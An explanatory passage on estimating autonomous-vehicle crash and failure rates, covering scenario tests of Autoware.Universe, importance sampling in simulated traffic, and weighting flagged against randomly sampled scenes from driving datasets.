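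*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) ran both kinds of test on the open-source system Autoware.Universe. The first used 14 types of scenario, each with dozens of cases at several levels of difficulty, and left out cases that required harder braking than people achieve. The second sent the system around a simulated town with realistic traffic.

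| Measure | Result for Autoware.Universe |
|---|---|
| Scenario types passed without any collision | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Individual cases passed | 499 of 723 (69%) |
| Crash rate in simulated traffic | 1 in about 330 miles |

These results are consistent, but the first two aren't enough to work out the third. The crash rate depends on how often each situation arises, but the scenario test chose its cases for coverage and difficulty. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, makes the same objection to crash rates from predefined scenarios. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) finds that the cut-ins that lead to crashes almost never occur in natural driving.

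The simulated town uses importance sampling to make crashes more frequent without distorting the estimated crash rate. Each outcome gets a weight equal to its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test. If an aggressive cut-in happens on one lap in 10,000 in natural traffic but one in 10 in the test, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

No weight can correct for scenes that had no chance of entering the test, which is why a flagged set needs a random sample beside it. If a share *p* of the archive is flagged, then

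overall failure rate = p × (failure rate in flagged scenes) + (1 − p) × (failure rate in the rest).

Suppose a search flags 1,000 of 20,000 scenes, and the planner fails in 30% of them. It also fails in 2 of 1,000 scenes drawn at random from the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or about 1.7%. With only two failures in the random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 2.2%.

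This calculation has to reverse the earlier cleaning. A scene that stands for ten near-duplicates counts ten times, and unavoidable collisions go back in, because they are still crashes even if the planner wasn't at fault.

The result is a failure rate per scene in that archive, not per mile on the road. The scenes in the Waymo and Argoverse datasets were selected for interest, so a random sample of them doesn't represent driving in general. Failure rates from altered scenes also need to be weighted by how often the alteration happens. If a planner fails in 10% of scenes where another driver ignores a red light, and one in 10,000 drivers facing a red light ignores it, the planner fails in one of every 100,000 encounters with a driver facing a red light.
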